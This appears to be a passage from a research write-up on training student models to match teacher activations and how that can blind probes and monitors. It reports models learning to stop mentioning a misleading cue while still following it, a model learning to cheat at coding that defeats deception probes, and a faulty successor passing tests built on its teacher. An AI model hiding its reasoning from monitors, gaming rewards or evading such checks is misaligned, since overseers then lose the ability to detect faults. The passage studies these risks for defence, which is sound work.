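The right-hand side is small whenever the hint loss is small. If d has length 1 and the two states are 0.1 apart, a teacher's score of 0.3 means the student's score is between 0.2 and 0.4. At zero loss, any tool that reads this state gives the same result for both models, including tools invented after training. Holding one probe out of training offers no protection, because the loss covers all probes at once, at least on the training inputs and at the matched layer.

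If the teacher's internal state reveals deception, the student's will too, so the training doesn't push the student to hide deception. The danger is that the student acts on something else, such as a feature in the dimensions that training leaves unconstrained when the student is larger than the teacher. The probe would then still read out what the teacher would have thought.

**Editing one direction** interferes less with most tools for checking a model. Preventive steering and concept ablation don't reward the student for a low reading, and they change only one or a few directions. A tool that reads the edited direction is most at risk, because the student may learn the trait along another direction, as in the BLOCK-EM experiments. Tools for unrelated traits should mostly stay useful, although an edit can affect other traits, as preventive steering did with refusal.

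### Matching only the rate of a behaviour

A loss can also damage a check that nobody meant to train on. The consistency methods ACT and BCT train a model to respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a clean one. Because a clean response never mentions the misleading cue, the model might learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*.

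Their alternative trains on one chosen behaviour and leaves the rest of the response free. For each question, the model writes N responses to the prompt with the cue and N to the prompt without it. A classifier T gives 1 to a response that chooses the suggested wrong answer and 0 to any other. If p is the rate of such responses with the cue and p_ref the rate without it, response i to the prompt with the cue earns

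r_i = −(p − p_ref)(T_i − p)

If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. When the rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Imran and colleagues compared this method with BCT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS. They trained both models with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on much harder questions with that cue and five others.

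| | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Large fall in both models | Smaller fall in both |
| Following the other cues, on average | Fall in Llama, no clear change in GPT-OSS | Fall in both |
| Mentioning the trained cue when it changed the answer | Large fall in both | Fall in GPT-OSS only |
| Mentioning the other cues when they changed the answer, on average | Large fall in both | No fall in Llama, rise in GPT-OSS |

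Control models trained with BCT on clean prompts only kept mentioning cues about as often as before, so the consistency loss itself caused the drop in mentions. Rate matching preserved the check better, but not perfectly, and it required more computation. It needed 16,384 sampled responses for 64 training questions, while BCT used 4,096 training examples.

Some of the measured switches may have nothing to do with the cue, because a model can switch answers by chance. Imran and colleagues also counted indirect references to the cue as mentions, and a monitor unaware of the cue might miss those references.

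They argue that ACT has the same problem as BCT but did not test this, and they measured written reasoning, not activations. Still, the result suggests that a hint loss that matches only the directions that matter leaves more of the student's state available as independent evidence than one that matches everything.

### Tests built on the teacher

Suppose a developer thoroughly examines and approves a model, then trains a successor to match its activations. If auditors test the successor with probes built on the approved model, it may pass because training made its activations resemble that model's, whether or not it shares the model's dispositions. This is an inference from how the loss works, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

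Suppose one successor in ten has a serious fault, and the tests flag 80% of faulty successors and 10% of sound ones. A successor that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being faulty. If matching makes faulty successors look so much like the teacher that the tests flag only 10% of them too, a successor that passes has a 10% chance of being faulty, the same as before testing.

The closest evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, who found that probes built on the original model still worked after training. But their trained model came directly from the original, and no loss made its activations match. Matching activations might also keep old probes accurate in a new model. Testing this would require training students with a known fault, with and without a hint loss, and measuring how often the teacher's probes detected it.

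The inference is more worrying when an AI system chooses the targets. A misaligned teacher could pass on the same appearance that got it approved, and a developer who relied on the old tests would be checking the successor against the teacher's own standard. Goodfire's idea of having a language model decide what each example teaches would also let an AI make such choices.

### Keeping some tools out of training

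The obvious safeguard is reserving some tools for testing and making them as different as possible from those used in training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a small version, in which researchers train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model against one set of probes and evaluate it with another. The reserved tools also need testing, because *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against one monitor can weaken another not used in training.

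A probe can lose accuracy even when training doesn't use the model's internals. In one experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, a model learned to cheat at coding through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, but a new probe trained on examples of the cheating still scored 1.00. Auditors should therefore train new probes on the finished student and apply them to its full state, not just the part that the projector translates. This requires labelled examples of the fault, which auditors may not have if nobody has seen it before.

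*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that companies run their evaluations on the version of a model from before any training on internals, and release it alongside the new one. A successor trained with a hint loss from the start has no such version. Its developer could train a second student on outputs alone for comparison, though this would require another training run. Interchange interventions would also help, because they test which features the student acts on.

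The objection would be much weaker if tools could read everything in a model. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the case against such training for language models unless interpretability becomes complete enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. Interpretability has progressed faster than many expected. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nanda replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because one that looks harmless could have a different role in combination with others.
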